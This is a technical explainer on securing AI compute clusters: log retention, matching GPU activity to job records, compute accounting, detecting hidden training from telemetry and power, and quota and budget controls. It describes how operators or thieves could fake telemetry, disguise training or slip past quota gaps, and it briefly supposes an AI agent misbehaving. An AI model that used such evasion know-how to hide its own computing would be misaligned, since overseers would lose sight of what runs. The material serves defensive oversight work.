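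In August 2024, cybersecurity agencies from several countries published *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which made secure storage and log integrity one of four priorities. In a legal summary of the guidance, Haq reports that identifying an incident can take up to 18 months and that default retention periods are often too short.

| Log | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Data Access entries | 30 days by default |
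| CloudTrail's built-in event history | 90 days |
| High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act | At least 6 months |
| US civilian agencies | At least 12 months, with the first 6 searchable |
| Systems that handle payment cards | At least 12 months |
| Google Cloud, Admin Activity entries | 400 days |
| Slurm's accounting database | No limit by default |

Searchable logs can be used immediately, while retrievable logs may first have to be restored from an archive. Vought's memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. It sets a minimum of six months, but its grading scale requires only three months at Level 3 and does not require six until Level 4.

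The previous US rules, from 2021, required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, including 12 in active storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. Vought withdrew those rules partly because storing so much data of unclear use was not practical or cost-effective for most agencies.

Most of the cost of keeping logs on an AI cluster comes from telemetry. The example cluster's 380 gigabytes a day would add up to 139 terabytes a year. A year of accounting records would take less than four gigabytes, even at five kilobytes for each of 2,000 daily jobs. A site can therefore keep the accounting records, which identify people and jobs, for much longer than the detailed telemetry.

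### Privacy and secrets in logs

Long retention also increases the harm that a leaked log can do. Prompts may contain customers' data or unpublished research. A stored script or environment variable may include an access key that a thief could still use two years later. Even login records can show when a person works, travels or is ill. A manager could use them to judge Moreau's working hours, although the site collected them for security.

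NIST's catalogue includes a control that limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has found necessary. None of FedRAMP's baselines requires this control. The catalogue also calls for organisations to involve lawyers before recording the content of users' sessions. In the EU, data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no single period for logs. In 2021, France's data protection authority recommended keeping most access logs for six months to a year.

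Secrets are safest when they are never recorded. A site can leave Slurm's option to store environment variables turned off and remove strings that match known key formats from scripts before saving them. A prompt's digest and token count are often enough to link a request to a bill, so the site can store the full text separately under tighter access rules. The site should also log investigators' searches, so that investigators can't browse colleagues' records unnoticed.

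A reasonable schedule for the example cluster would set a different period for each kind of record.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, submissions and log-store searches | 18 months | Covers slow intrusions and takes little space |
| Accounting records | As long as the financial records they support | The bill depends on them |
| Model digests and parent models | As long as any derived model is in use, and at least 18 months | They contain little personal data, and lineage is hard to reconstruct |
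| Job scripts, with secrets removed | 12 months | They show what a job was meant to run |
| Full prompts | 30 days, with restricted access | They are the most sensitive records |
| Full-rate telemetry | 30 days, then a summary for each job | It takes the most space |

Thirty days is a short time to keep prompts, because an investigator might discover an agent's misbehaviour after its instructions have been deleted. A site that gives agents broad powers could reasonably keep their prompts for six months and human users' prompts for less. Whatever the schedule, staff should be able to pause deletion as soon as someone reports an unexplained job.

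Deletion can conflict with tamper protection. If a password gets into write-once storage, nobody can remove it before the lock expires. The site can change the password to make the logged copy useless, but it can't change a customer's medical history that was logged in a prompt. One solution is to encrypt each sensitive record with its own key and keep the keys in ordinary storage, so that the site can make the locked copy unreadable by destroying its key.

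Hash chains need a similar adjustment, because nobody can recompute a record's digest once the record is gone. The site can hash each record together with a random value and chain the resulting digests. It can later delete the record and the random value but keep the digest, and the rest of the chain will still pass the check. Without the random value, someone could recover a short record, such as a user name, by hashing every name in the staff directory and comparing the digests. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a log server delete old events under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else.

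## Checking the records against the hardware

Even a well-protected log can be wrong or incomplete, so staff also need to compare it with measurements of the machines. This lets them check whether every busy GPU has a job record and whether each job is running the computation described in its record.

If someone with an administrator's password runs a program on an empty node, a GPU is busy with no matching job in the records. If a thief uses Moreau's password to submit a password-cracking program under the name "finetune", every busy GPU has a matching job, so an auditor can detect the theft only by asking the second question.

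### Finding activity that no job covers

Reconciliation means matching two sets of records that should agree and listing the differences. On a cluster it takes four steps.

1. Take each job's GPUs, start time and end time from the scheduler.
2. Take the periods when each GPU was busy from telemetry.
3. Match the two by GPU and time, allowing for clock error.
4. List every busy period that no job covers.

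A node name is enough for a job that has the whole node. On a shared node, the site also needs to record which of the eight GPUs each job received.

Suppose one day's list for the example cluster contains 384 GPU-hours.

- 2 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 384 GPU-hours
- 384 GPU-hours × $3 = $1,152
- 384 ÷ 24,576 = 1.6% of capacity

This activity would not appear in the bills, because without a job there is no accounting record and no charge. It would not stand out in the cluster's total activity either. Suppose jobs had reserved the other 126 nodes all day and kept their GPUs active 61% of the time, the share that Lei and colleagues measured.

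| Compared | GPU-hours reserved | GPU-hours busy | Visible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 24,192 | 15,141 | None, since jobs reserved far more time than the GPUs were busy |
| The two nodes | 0 | 384 | Sixteen GPUs worked all day without a job |

The idle time inside ordinary jobs hides the extra work in the total.

Some activity that no job record covers is innocent. An administrator may be testing a repaired node, or a program may have kept running after its job ended. If Slurm discarded records during a database failure, a legitimate job can also look like an intruder's. Staff should check the maintenance log and the state of the database before they suspect anyone. They should also list GPUs that send no readings, because an intruder who controls a node can switch off its monitoring.

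That intruder could also send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the operator's control reads a GPU's built-in counters and can invent values or replay old ones from a permitted job.

Readings from a power meter outside the node are harder to falsify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an idle Nvidia A100 at 63 to 96 watts in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and a fully loaded one at about 370 watts in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). At those rates, eight idle GPUs would draw between 500 and 770 watts, and eight fully loaded ones would draw almost 3,000. A meter on the node's power supply could therefore show that a supposedly idle node was running a workload.

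### Matching GPU readings to jobs at Indiana University

*Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* describes how Indiana University links GPU activity to Slurm jobs. Nvidia GPUs can keep a record of each process's ID, start time, running time and peak memory, and the share of its running time when the GPU was active. The university's older GPUs hold 4,000 such records by default and then overwrite the oldest.

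1. When a job ends, Slurm runs a script on its nodes.
2. The script reads the process records from the GPUs that the job had reserved.
3. It copies them into AdminComment, a text field in the job's Slurm record, and clears them from the GPUs.
4. Once a day, other scripts extract the data and calculate one utilisation figure for each job.

The calculation weights each process by its running time:

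job utilisation = sum of (process utilisation × process running time) ÷ (number of GPUs × job running time)

If a job holds two GPUs for ten hours but runs only one process, which keeps one GPU active 80% of the time, its utilisation is (0.8 × 10) ÷ (2 × 10), or 40%. As with nvidia-smi, a GPU counts as active whenever anything is running on it.

The matching went wrong in several ways.

| Error | Cause | Remedy |
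|---|---|---|
| Two jobs on one node each received both jobs' records | The script read GPUs that belonged to the other job | Read only the GPUs available to the job |
| Process records were hard to tell apart | Different nodes can use the same process IDs | Store the start time and the GPU's serial number |
| Readings came from the wrong GPU | Slurm seemed to hand out GPUs in reverse order | Reverse the order in Slurm's configuration |
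| Some records were incomplete | AdminComment holds only 65,535 characters | Store fewer or shorter fields (under consideration) |

The first and third errors are the most serious for an investigation, because they can attribute one user's activity to another.

Indiana designed the method to measure how efficiently jobs use GPUs, and it would need an addition to find unrecorded work. The script runs only when a job ends, so a program on an unreserved node doesn't trigger it. The program's records could stay on the GPU until the next job there finished, and the script might then attribute them to that job. Comparing each process's start time with the job's would reveal the mistake. A site could also read every GPU on a fixed schedule, whether or not a job is using it.

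Between July 2020 and March 2023, users ran 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs on the two university systems that Weakley and colleagues studied. About 53% of those jobs never used a GPU. Reserved but idle GPUs would therefore be too common at a similar university to treat as a security warning. GPUs that are busy without a job should be much rarer, and staff could realistically investigate every case.

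### Compute accounting

Reconciliation depends on the people running the cluster wanting to find discrepancies. Compute accounting is a proposal for checking a data centre whose operator may be dishonest, for example under an international agreement that limits AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an outside inspector measuring how much computing the AI chips did and checking that declared work explains a high share of it. If little computing is left unexplained, the operator can't have run a large secret job on those chips.

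Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a stricter version in which all workloads must add up to the data centre's total capacity. A tamper-proof processor beside each chip would produce signed receipts for its work and confirm when it was idle. On the example cluster, one day's sum might look like this:

capacity = verified work + verified idle time + unexplained remainder

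24,576 = 21,500 + 2,692 + 384 GPU-hours

The name "compute accounting" is easy to confuse with Slurm's job accounting. Earlier papers also used it for a simple estimate of how much computing a customer had consumed, without comparing that estimate to declared work.

The sum is difficult because an operator may declare work as a number of arithmetic operations, while capacity is in GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues' simplest conversion assumes that the work ran efficiently:

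GPU-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose each GPU can do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, and the 64-GPU job did 9.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in its 640 GPU-hours, which is an efficiency of 40%. If the inspector assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 512 GPU-hours, and an honest operator has to explain the other 128. If the inspector assumes 40% but the job achieved 50%, the job needed only 512 GPU-hours, and the operator can use the other 128 secretly.

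Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate of efficiency because it leaves less room for cheating. To limit false alarms, they suggest choosing a level achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it. The estimate matters a great deal because real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

Even an honest count of operations can be too low if it leaves out the calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a declared run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

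Another approach is to estimate the operations from electricity:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter records only total electricity use, and the same total could correspond to very different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mainly with the number format. Even within one common format, it varied twofold.

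They calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of what the machine could do in the same period, even if the inspector could confirm the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. In an actual test, they hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity, so the weakness is real, although the calculated limit may be too pessimistic.

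Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware would reduce the limit to about 0.34, but only if the inspector also knew the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. The limit fell to 0.059 under further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembled one of two measured kinds of model computation. If that single-GPU result applied to the whole example cluster, 1,450 GPU-hours of hidden work a day would still be possible, almost four times the work on the two unexplained nodes.

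All versions of compute accounting also assume that the inspector knows about every chip, because an undeclared data centre would not appear in the sum. The declared work must have happened, which the inspector can test by re-running samples of it. The operator must not count the same work twice, and the meters must be secure. Staff who trust their own scheduler can avoid most of these problems by reconciling GPU-hours directly.

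### Checking what a job computes

Once the site has traced every busy GPU to a recorded job, it can check whether the job descriptions are accurate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers could probably tell from data they already collected whether a customer was training or running a model.

One way to check a job is to compare it with earlier runs of the same work. In *Deriving Workload Expectations*, Fullop and Layman did this at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They joined Slurm records to measurements such as processor load and memory use, then calculated the average and normal spread at each moment of a job. Many workloads were very consistent between runs. But the method produced false alarms, partly because it made so many comparisons. A job could also look abnormal because its user had changed the program and kept the old name.

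A different approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Zou, Li and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Clemson University published an early study of this approach for GPU clusters, *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (2020). They collected 83 authorised programs, mostly from scientific benchmark suites, and 17 unauthorised ones, including cryptocurrency miners and password crackers.

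Their classifier was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. Its inputs were regular readings of power, GPU activity, memory use and memory traffic, and a list of events, such as when a calculation started on the GPU, how long it lasted and how much data moved. The network had separate layers for the events. It also had a step that filled in missing readings, because nvidia-smi lost about 30% of samples on average.

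The system was over 95% accurate on three generations of Nvidia GPU (the K40, P100 and V100). That was promising in 2020, but a 5% error rate would misclassify 100 of the example cluster's 2,000 daily jobs, too many to investigate every day. Zou and colleagues also relied on scientific computing having a small set of recognisable programs. On an AI cluster, a thief may run the same kind of training as everyone else, so identifying Moreau's job as model training would not show whether Moreau's team wanted the model.

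Two studies from 2026 focus on distinguishing training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide without slowing the job, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their random forest classifier, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified training with 98.2% accuracy.

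The classifier also labelled about 3% of other work as training. If 1,000 of the example cluster's daily jobs were not training and the same rate applied to whole jobs, staff would get about 30 false alarms a day. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had not seen that kind of disguise before. All these results depend on telemetry that has not been falsified.

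Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and taking ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the program updated the model's weights, because power use briefly dipped. Attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. After adding a rule to detect the dip, Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 98% of even the hardest cases.

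Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned only from permitted work, in this case an idle GPU and one small model answering requests, and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among those requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is low for one GPU, but the same rate across 1,024 GPUs would produce about 2,800 false alarms a day. The true rate is also uncertain because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

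An alarm from this detector means that the GPU did something undeclared, though not necessarily training. The detector therefore comes closer to checking whether a job matches its record. But it needs sample recordings of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the samples, the detector flagged nearly all of it. If the samples secretly included training, the detector could miss hidden training, so someone independent has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. The method suits servers that run the same few models every day much better than a research cluster where users keep changing their programs.

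### Detecting training from a building's power

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham's October 2026 study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examines whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough to detect training. When many GPUs train a model together, they calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls at the same pace. In the study's model, inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

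The rhythm of real training drifts as chips heat up or networks slow down, so the detector has to follow it.

1. It divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It finds the path through the frames that best follows a strong, slowly changing frequency. The Viterbi algorithm does this without checking every path separately.
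4. It reports training if the path's score is above a set threshold.

path score = (total strength along the path − penalty for frequency changes) ÷ number of frames

In simulation, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day.

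The researchers therefore also combined the results from a whole day, which reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run. The strongest hiding strategy they tried could conceal training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of the runs that used it were caught within a day. In a small experiment with real training, that strategy needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

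These detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. Because they set the alarm threshold using simulated inference, the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in a real building. Large-batch inference and a GPU's power controls can also produce a regular rhythm in power use. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, even if the operator installed them for ordinary reasons. Finding out how common these problems are would require readings from real clusters.

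The method is poorly suited to the example cluster, because training is normal there and detecting it would not identify an unauthorised job. The simulations also assumed one dominant run, which usually had 90% of the AI computing power and never less than 20%, while the 64-GPU job used only 6% of the cluster's GPUs. The method is better suited to a data centre that is supposed to run only inference, where a large training run would itself be a violation. Before relying on it, an inspector would need to reset the threshold with readings taken in that building when somebody had confirmed that no training was under way.

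## Quotas, budgets and alerts

Comparing records with hardware can reveal misuse only after it has started. A site can also set limits in advance, so that a thief or a faulty program can use only part of the cluster. How well a limit works depends on what happens when someone reaches it.

### Quota, budget and alert

- A quota is a limit that the system enforces by refusing, delaying or stopping work.
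- A budget is a planned amount of use or spending for a period. It stops nothing unless the site also enforces it as a quota.
- An alert is a message sent when a measured value crosses a set line or leaves its expected range.

Suppose team C plans to use 150,000 GPU-hours a month, worth $450,000 at $3 each. If the plan is only a budget, the team can exceed it and explain the overrun later. If the site adds an alert at 90%, someone gets an email at 135,000 GPU-hours, but the jobs keep running. If the site sets a quota of 150,000 GPU-hours, the scheduler stops the team's work when it reaches that limit.

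Cloud companies use the words "quota", "budget" and "alert" loosely. A budget in Microsoft Azure only sends alerts, while one kind of Google Cloud budget is really a quota.

### Use at one time and use over a month

A quota can limit how many GPUs a team holds at once, or how many GPU-hours it uses in total over a period. Suppose each of the four teams may hold 256 GPUs at once. Over a 30-day month, one team could use:

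256 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 184,320 GPU-hours

That is 34,320 more than team C's budget, or about $103,000. A monthly total has the opposite weakness. If team C had a limit of 150,000 GPU-hours and no limit on simultaneous use, it could take the whole cluster for six days:

150,000 GPU-hours ÷ 1,024 GPUs = 146 hours

The limit on simultaneous use is more useful against theft because it slows the loss. A thief using team C's account could spend at most $768 an hour on 256 GPUs, compared with $3,072 an hour on all 1,024.

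Companies that sell access to models limit both spending and the rate of use. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on its Scale tier can spend up to $200,000 a month. Each minute, they can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to ten million input tokens, not counting text reused from a cache, and receive up to two million output tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this much use would cost $100 a minute. Someone with a stolen key could therefore use up the monthly cap in about 33 hours without exceeding the rate limit. Anthropic also restricts how quickly a customer's use can grow, which would slow the thief at first.

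### From use to cost

The two basic formulas are:

cluster cost = GPUs reserved × hours reserved × price per GPU-hour

hosted-model cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Under the first formula, teams pay for idle time. If a researcher reserves one eight-GPU node for an interactive session at 6 p.m. on Friday and forgets it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the team pays for 504 GPU-hours, or $1,512.

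With hosted models, unexpected bills usually come from agents, which call a model repeatedly and often resend the same material. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, each with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the prices above, the task costs $50 for input and $5 for output. Providers may charge less for repeated text that they have cached, so the actual bill could be lower. By comparison, *Our AI agent experience* (Mohen and Cohen, 2026), an opinion article in *Fortune*, estimates that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month.

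A site can report computing costs to the team that incurred them (showback) or charge the team for them (chargeback). With showback, team C's monthly report lists $1,920 for the weekend's 64-GPU job, but a central fund pays. With chargeback, the $1,920 comes out of team C's budget.

Chargeback gives a manager a stronger reason than showback does to question an unfamiliar job, but it also gives people a reason to tag their work with another team's project. A site with unreliable records should probably start with showback, because a job attributed to the wrong team then leads to a correction rather than a dispute over money.

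Somebody also has to pay for GPUs that no job reserves. If each GPU-hour costs the site $3 and jobs reserve only 80% of the cluster, the site has to charge $3.75 per reserved GPU-hour to recover its costs, or cover the difference itself.

### Limits in Slurm

Slurm doesn't enforce the limits in its accounting database by default. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, an administrator has to include "limits" in the AccountingStorageEnforce option. Otherwise, Slurm could start a 512-GPU job for a user whose limit is listed in the database as 64 GPUs. The simplest way to check that a limit is enforced is to submit a job slightly over it.

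The same option accepts the value "nojobs", which SchedMD suggests for sites that want limits but don't care about utilisation. A site that used it would have working quotas but no accounting records of its jobs.

Administrators can set limits at several levels. A partition is a named group of nodes. A quality of service, or QOS, is a named set of limits and priorities that a site can attach to a partition or let users request for a job. An association links a user to a team's account on a cluster. Slurm checks them in this order:

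1. The partition's QOS
2. The job's QOS
3. The user's association
4. The team's account, then any accounts above it
5. The whole cluster's association
6. The partition's own settings

For each limit, Slurm generally uses the first value it finds. In SchedMD's example, the partition's QOS allows 20 running jobs and the user's association allows four, so the user can run 20. If an administrator lowered the user's limit to four to contain a stolen account, the account could still run 20 jobs.

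Limits on a group's combined use are an exception. If team C may hold 256 GPUs in total, Slurm applies that limit even if a member such as Moreau has a higher limit of their own. A partition's limits on running time and node count also normally apply, whatever the other levels allow.

| Slurm setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GrpTRES | GPUs that a group holds at once | New jobs wait |
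| GrpSubmitJobs | Jobs that a group has submitted and not finished | Slurm refuses new jobs |
| GrpTRESRunMins | GPU-minutes that running jobs could still use | New jobs wait |
| GrpTRESMins | Total GPU-minutes that a group has used | Slurm kills the group's running GPU jobs and starts no more |

Team C's 150,000 GPU-hours would be a GrpTRESMins value of 9,000,000 GPU-minutes. But this is not automatically a monthly limit, because Slurm gradually reduces the past use it counts. The default half-life is seven days, so 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after a week and 250 after two. With steady use, the counted total levels off at:

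daily use × 7 ÷ ln 2 = daily use × 10.1

At 5,000 GPU-hours a day, Slurm's decayed count levels off at about 50,500, a third of the limit. Team C could use almost 15,000 GPU-hours a day indefinitely, almost three times its budget, without reaching the limit. To enforce a true monthly quota, the administrator has to turn off the decay and have Slurm reset the count each month. Those settings also change how past use affects a team's place in the queue.

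A QOS can change how much of a job's use Slurm counts. A site might encourage work at night with a usage factor of 0.5, which counts each hour as half an hour. With a factor of zero, the job adds nothing to the total, so a thief who can use that QOS escapes the monthly quota.

Slurm doesn't apply a limit on a specific type of GPU to requests that don't name a type. In SchedMD's example, a user limited to one Tesla GPU requests two GPUs without naming a type, and Slurm may assign two Teslas. A site can prevent this with a plugin that rejects such requests.

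### Starting only jobs that can finish

Suppose team C has 500 GPU-hours left this month and Moreau submits the ten-hour job on 64 GPUs. By default, Slurm starts the job because the team is still below its limit. If the team is running nothing else, it reaches the limit after 7.8 hours and Slurm kills the job. The team has spent $1,500 on the job and keeps only the work saved in the last checkpoint.

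With AccountingStorageEnforce set to "safe", Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the limit. A job that needs 640 GPU-hours waits if fewer than 640 remain. Slurm uses the requested running time for this check, so a user who requests ten hours for a three-hour job may wait unnecessarily.

The safe option also protects a thief's job once it is running, because Slurm won't kill the job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit afterwards. Staff have to cancel the job themselves or delete the user's association, which immediately cancels all of that user's running and waiting jobs, including legitimate ones. Most research clusters could still reasonably turn the option on, because ordinary users reach their limits far more often than thieves do.

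### Kubernetes quotas and Kueue

Kubernetes has a built-in object, ResourceQuota, that limits what a namespace can request at once. If team C's namespace has a quota of 256 GPUs, the API server rejects any new pod that would take the total above 256. The quota doesn't count GPU-hours over a month.

The quota also works badly for large training jobs because Kubernetes checks each pod separately. Suppose team C already holds 216 GPUs and Moreau submits a job with eight pods of eight GPUs each. Kubernetes can create five pods before the quota blocks the other three. If the job needs all eight pods to start, the five pods leave 40 GPUs idle, at a cost of $120 an hour.

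Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, solves this by deciding on the whole job.

1. The user submits a job with a label that names one of the team's queues.
2. Kueue suspends the job before Kubernetes creates any pods.
3. Kueue compares the job's total request with the team's quota.
4. When the whole job fits, Kueue releases it and Kubernetes creates the pods.

Kueue can also put several teams' quotas in a group called a cohort, whose members may borrow one another's unused capacity. If team A has a quota of 256 GPUs but uses only 100, team C can borrow the other 156. The administrator can set a borrowing limit for team C and a lending limit for team A.

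By default, if team A needs its GPUs back, it has to wait until team C's jobs release them. An administrator can instead let Kueue stop team C's borrowing jobs, in which case those jobs should save checkpoints often.

Borrowing makes better use of expensive hardware, but it raises the possible loss from a stolen account. If the other three teams were idle, a thief using team C's account could borrow all their GPUs and spend up to $3,072 an hour. A borrowing limit of 64 GPUs would hold team C to 320 GPUs and $960 an hour.

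By default, Kueue ignores jobs without a queue label, so a user could avoid its quota by leaving out one line. A site should therefore require the label or keep a ResourceQuota as well.

### Which cloud budgets stop spending

If an organisation rents its GPUs, its cloud budget usually won't stop a runaway bill. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets, crossing a threshold triggers a notification but leaves the customer's machines running. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes an alerts-only budget that works the same way. AWS also sends notifications and offers optional automatic actions.

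Google Cloud introduced a stronger control, the spend cap, in 2026 and made it generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). A spend cap pauses new use of a service for the rest of the month. But according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, it covers only four services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Ordinary rented machines keep running and incurring charges, so the cap wouldn't stop a thief who had rented 512 GPUs.

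Model providers can limit spending more easily because they can refuse the next request. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which lets requests continue, from a hard limit, which rejects them. Anthropic rejects requests above a customer's spend limit, and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace.

| Control | What happens at the line | Delay |
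|---|---|---|
| Azure budget | Notification | Cost data takes 8–24 hours, and Azure checks budgets every 24 hours |
| AWS budget | Notification or a chosen action | Updates up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Notification | Costs usually appear within a day, sometimes later |
| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of one service in one project pauses | Faster than the bill, but not instant |
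| OpenAI hard limit | OpenAI rejects requests | Not instant, with a small overrun possible |
| Anthropic spend limit | Anthropic rejects requests | No published figure |

A similar cap in Google AI Studio has a delay of about ten minutes, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Customers pay for anything they use during the delay.

Azure and Google Cloud can send budget alerts to a program the customer writes, which can then shut down rented machines. On Google Cloud, the program can also disable billing for the whole project, but this stops the project's services and may cause Google to delete some resources. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes two less drastic options, blocking new machines or stopping selected ones, either automatically or after a person approves.

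A budget action that blocks new machines doesn't stop those a thief has already started. An action that stops specific machines works only on those the customer selected in advance, which won't include the thief's new ones. AWS also warns that its Auto Scaling service may restart or replace machines that a budget action has stopped.

By default, Google Cloud's alerts-only budgets subtract credits and discounts from spending before checking it against the threshold. A research group with $100,000 of free credits could lose most of them to a thief without receiving an alert, because its net bill would still be zero. The group can avoid this by setting the budget to ignore credits and discounts.

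Google Cloud's spend caps use list prices without savings, so they don't have this problem. But if someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless the amount is also raised. If staff lifted the cap to restore a service before finding the thief, the thief could keep spending without a cap.

On Anthropic's platform, a spend limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including managed agent sessions. An organisation-wide limit covers all usage.

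A provider can also change what a limit does. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed new OpenAI project caps that rejected requests above the limit. OpenAI later made them soft thresholds, according to wording a user quoted in the forum post *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. In another post, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that a test project had passed its $1 limit with only a warning email. The software company Torii dates the return of hard limits to 22 July 2026. Customers should test a cap with a small amount when they set it up, and again when the provider changes its documentation.

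### Two thefts and two late warnings

Suppose a thief rents or reserves 512 GPUs at $3 an hour, and the bill updates after 24 hours.

512 GPUs × 24 hours × $3 = $36,864

Each hour of delay costs $1,536. An AWS update after eight hours would limit the loss to $12,288. On Azure, the cost data could take 24 hours to arrive, the next budget check could come 24 hours after that, and the email could take another hour. The loss would then be $75,264 after 49 hours, if someone read the email at once.

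The update might not produce an alert. The $36,864 is only 8% of team C's $450,000 monthly budget. If the team had already spent 60%, the theft would take it to 68%, and Google Cloud's default alerts are at 50%, 90% and 100%.

On the site's own cluster, the scheduler records the reservation when the job starts, so an alert on any user holding more than 128 GPUs could arrive within minutes, without waiting for a bill. A quota of 64 GPUs per user would cut the 24-hour loss to $4,608 even if nobody noticed the job.

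A slower theft is harder to detect. Suppose team C normally uses 5,000 GPU-hours a day, which uses up its budget in exactly 30 days, and a thief with a team member's password runs another 16 GPUs all day, adding 384 GPU-hours.

150,000 ÷ 5,384 = 27.9 days

The team reaches its limit on day 28 instead of day 30. The earlier thresholds barely move.

| Share of budget | Normal month | Month with theft |
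|---|---|---|
| 50% | End of day 15 | Day 14 |
| 90% | End of day 27 | Day 26 |
| 100% | End of day 30 | Day 28 |

By the time the team reaches 100% of its budget, the thief has used about 10,700 GPU-hours, worth $32,000. If the site enforces the budget as a quota, this limits the bill, but the team loses the same number of GPU-hours of its own work in the last two days.

A forecast could warn the team earlier. Azure, AWS and Google Cloud can all send alerts when they expect spending to exceed a budget. At 5,384 GPU-hours a day, team C would use 161,520 in the month, and a good forecast could show that within the first week. But this works only because the team's budget has no slack. If the budget were 170,000, neither the forecast nor the final total would exceed it, and the manager would need a statistical alert to notice that daily use was 7.7% above normal.

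### Employee spending caps in 2026

Companies had the same problems when employees began to use AI agents heavily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that some companies ranked staff by token use in 2025, but that several were limiting use by June 2026. According to Constantin, the most AI-intensive companies spend $7,500 per employee per month.

| Company | Reported measure | Reported figure |
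|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cap on AI coding tools | $1,500 per person per tool each month |
| Accenture | Central funding for Claude, with the rest charged to projects | $29 per person each month |
| Meta | Tighter control of spending on Anthropic and other tools | None |
| Microsoft | Closer monitoring of heavy users | No cap reported |

Uber's case shows that a budget does little to limit spending without a quota. Zhang (张) reports in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, a Chinese article on the shift from racing to use tokens to saving them, that Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the whole year by April. It must have been spending at about three times the planned rate or more. Uber introduced its cap only afterwards, and because the cap applies to each tool separately, an employee with two tools could still spend $3,000 a month.

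The Microsoft figures in TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* are weaker evidence, because they come from a spreadsheet that employees filled in voluntarily. Only around 350 of more than 223,000 employees gave figures, with a median of about $300 a month. One reported spending $28,000 in 28 days, which TechRadar warns could be a mistake. Despite its headline, the article describes monitoring, not a spending limit.

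Mohen and Cohen cite an internal Accenture announcement, obtained by the news site 404 Media, under which the $29 limit on central funding began on 1 October. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one said they had lost access entirely. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access.

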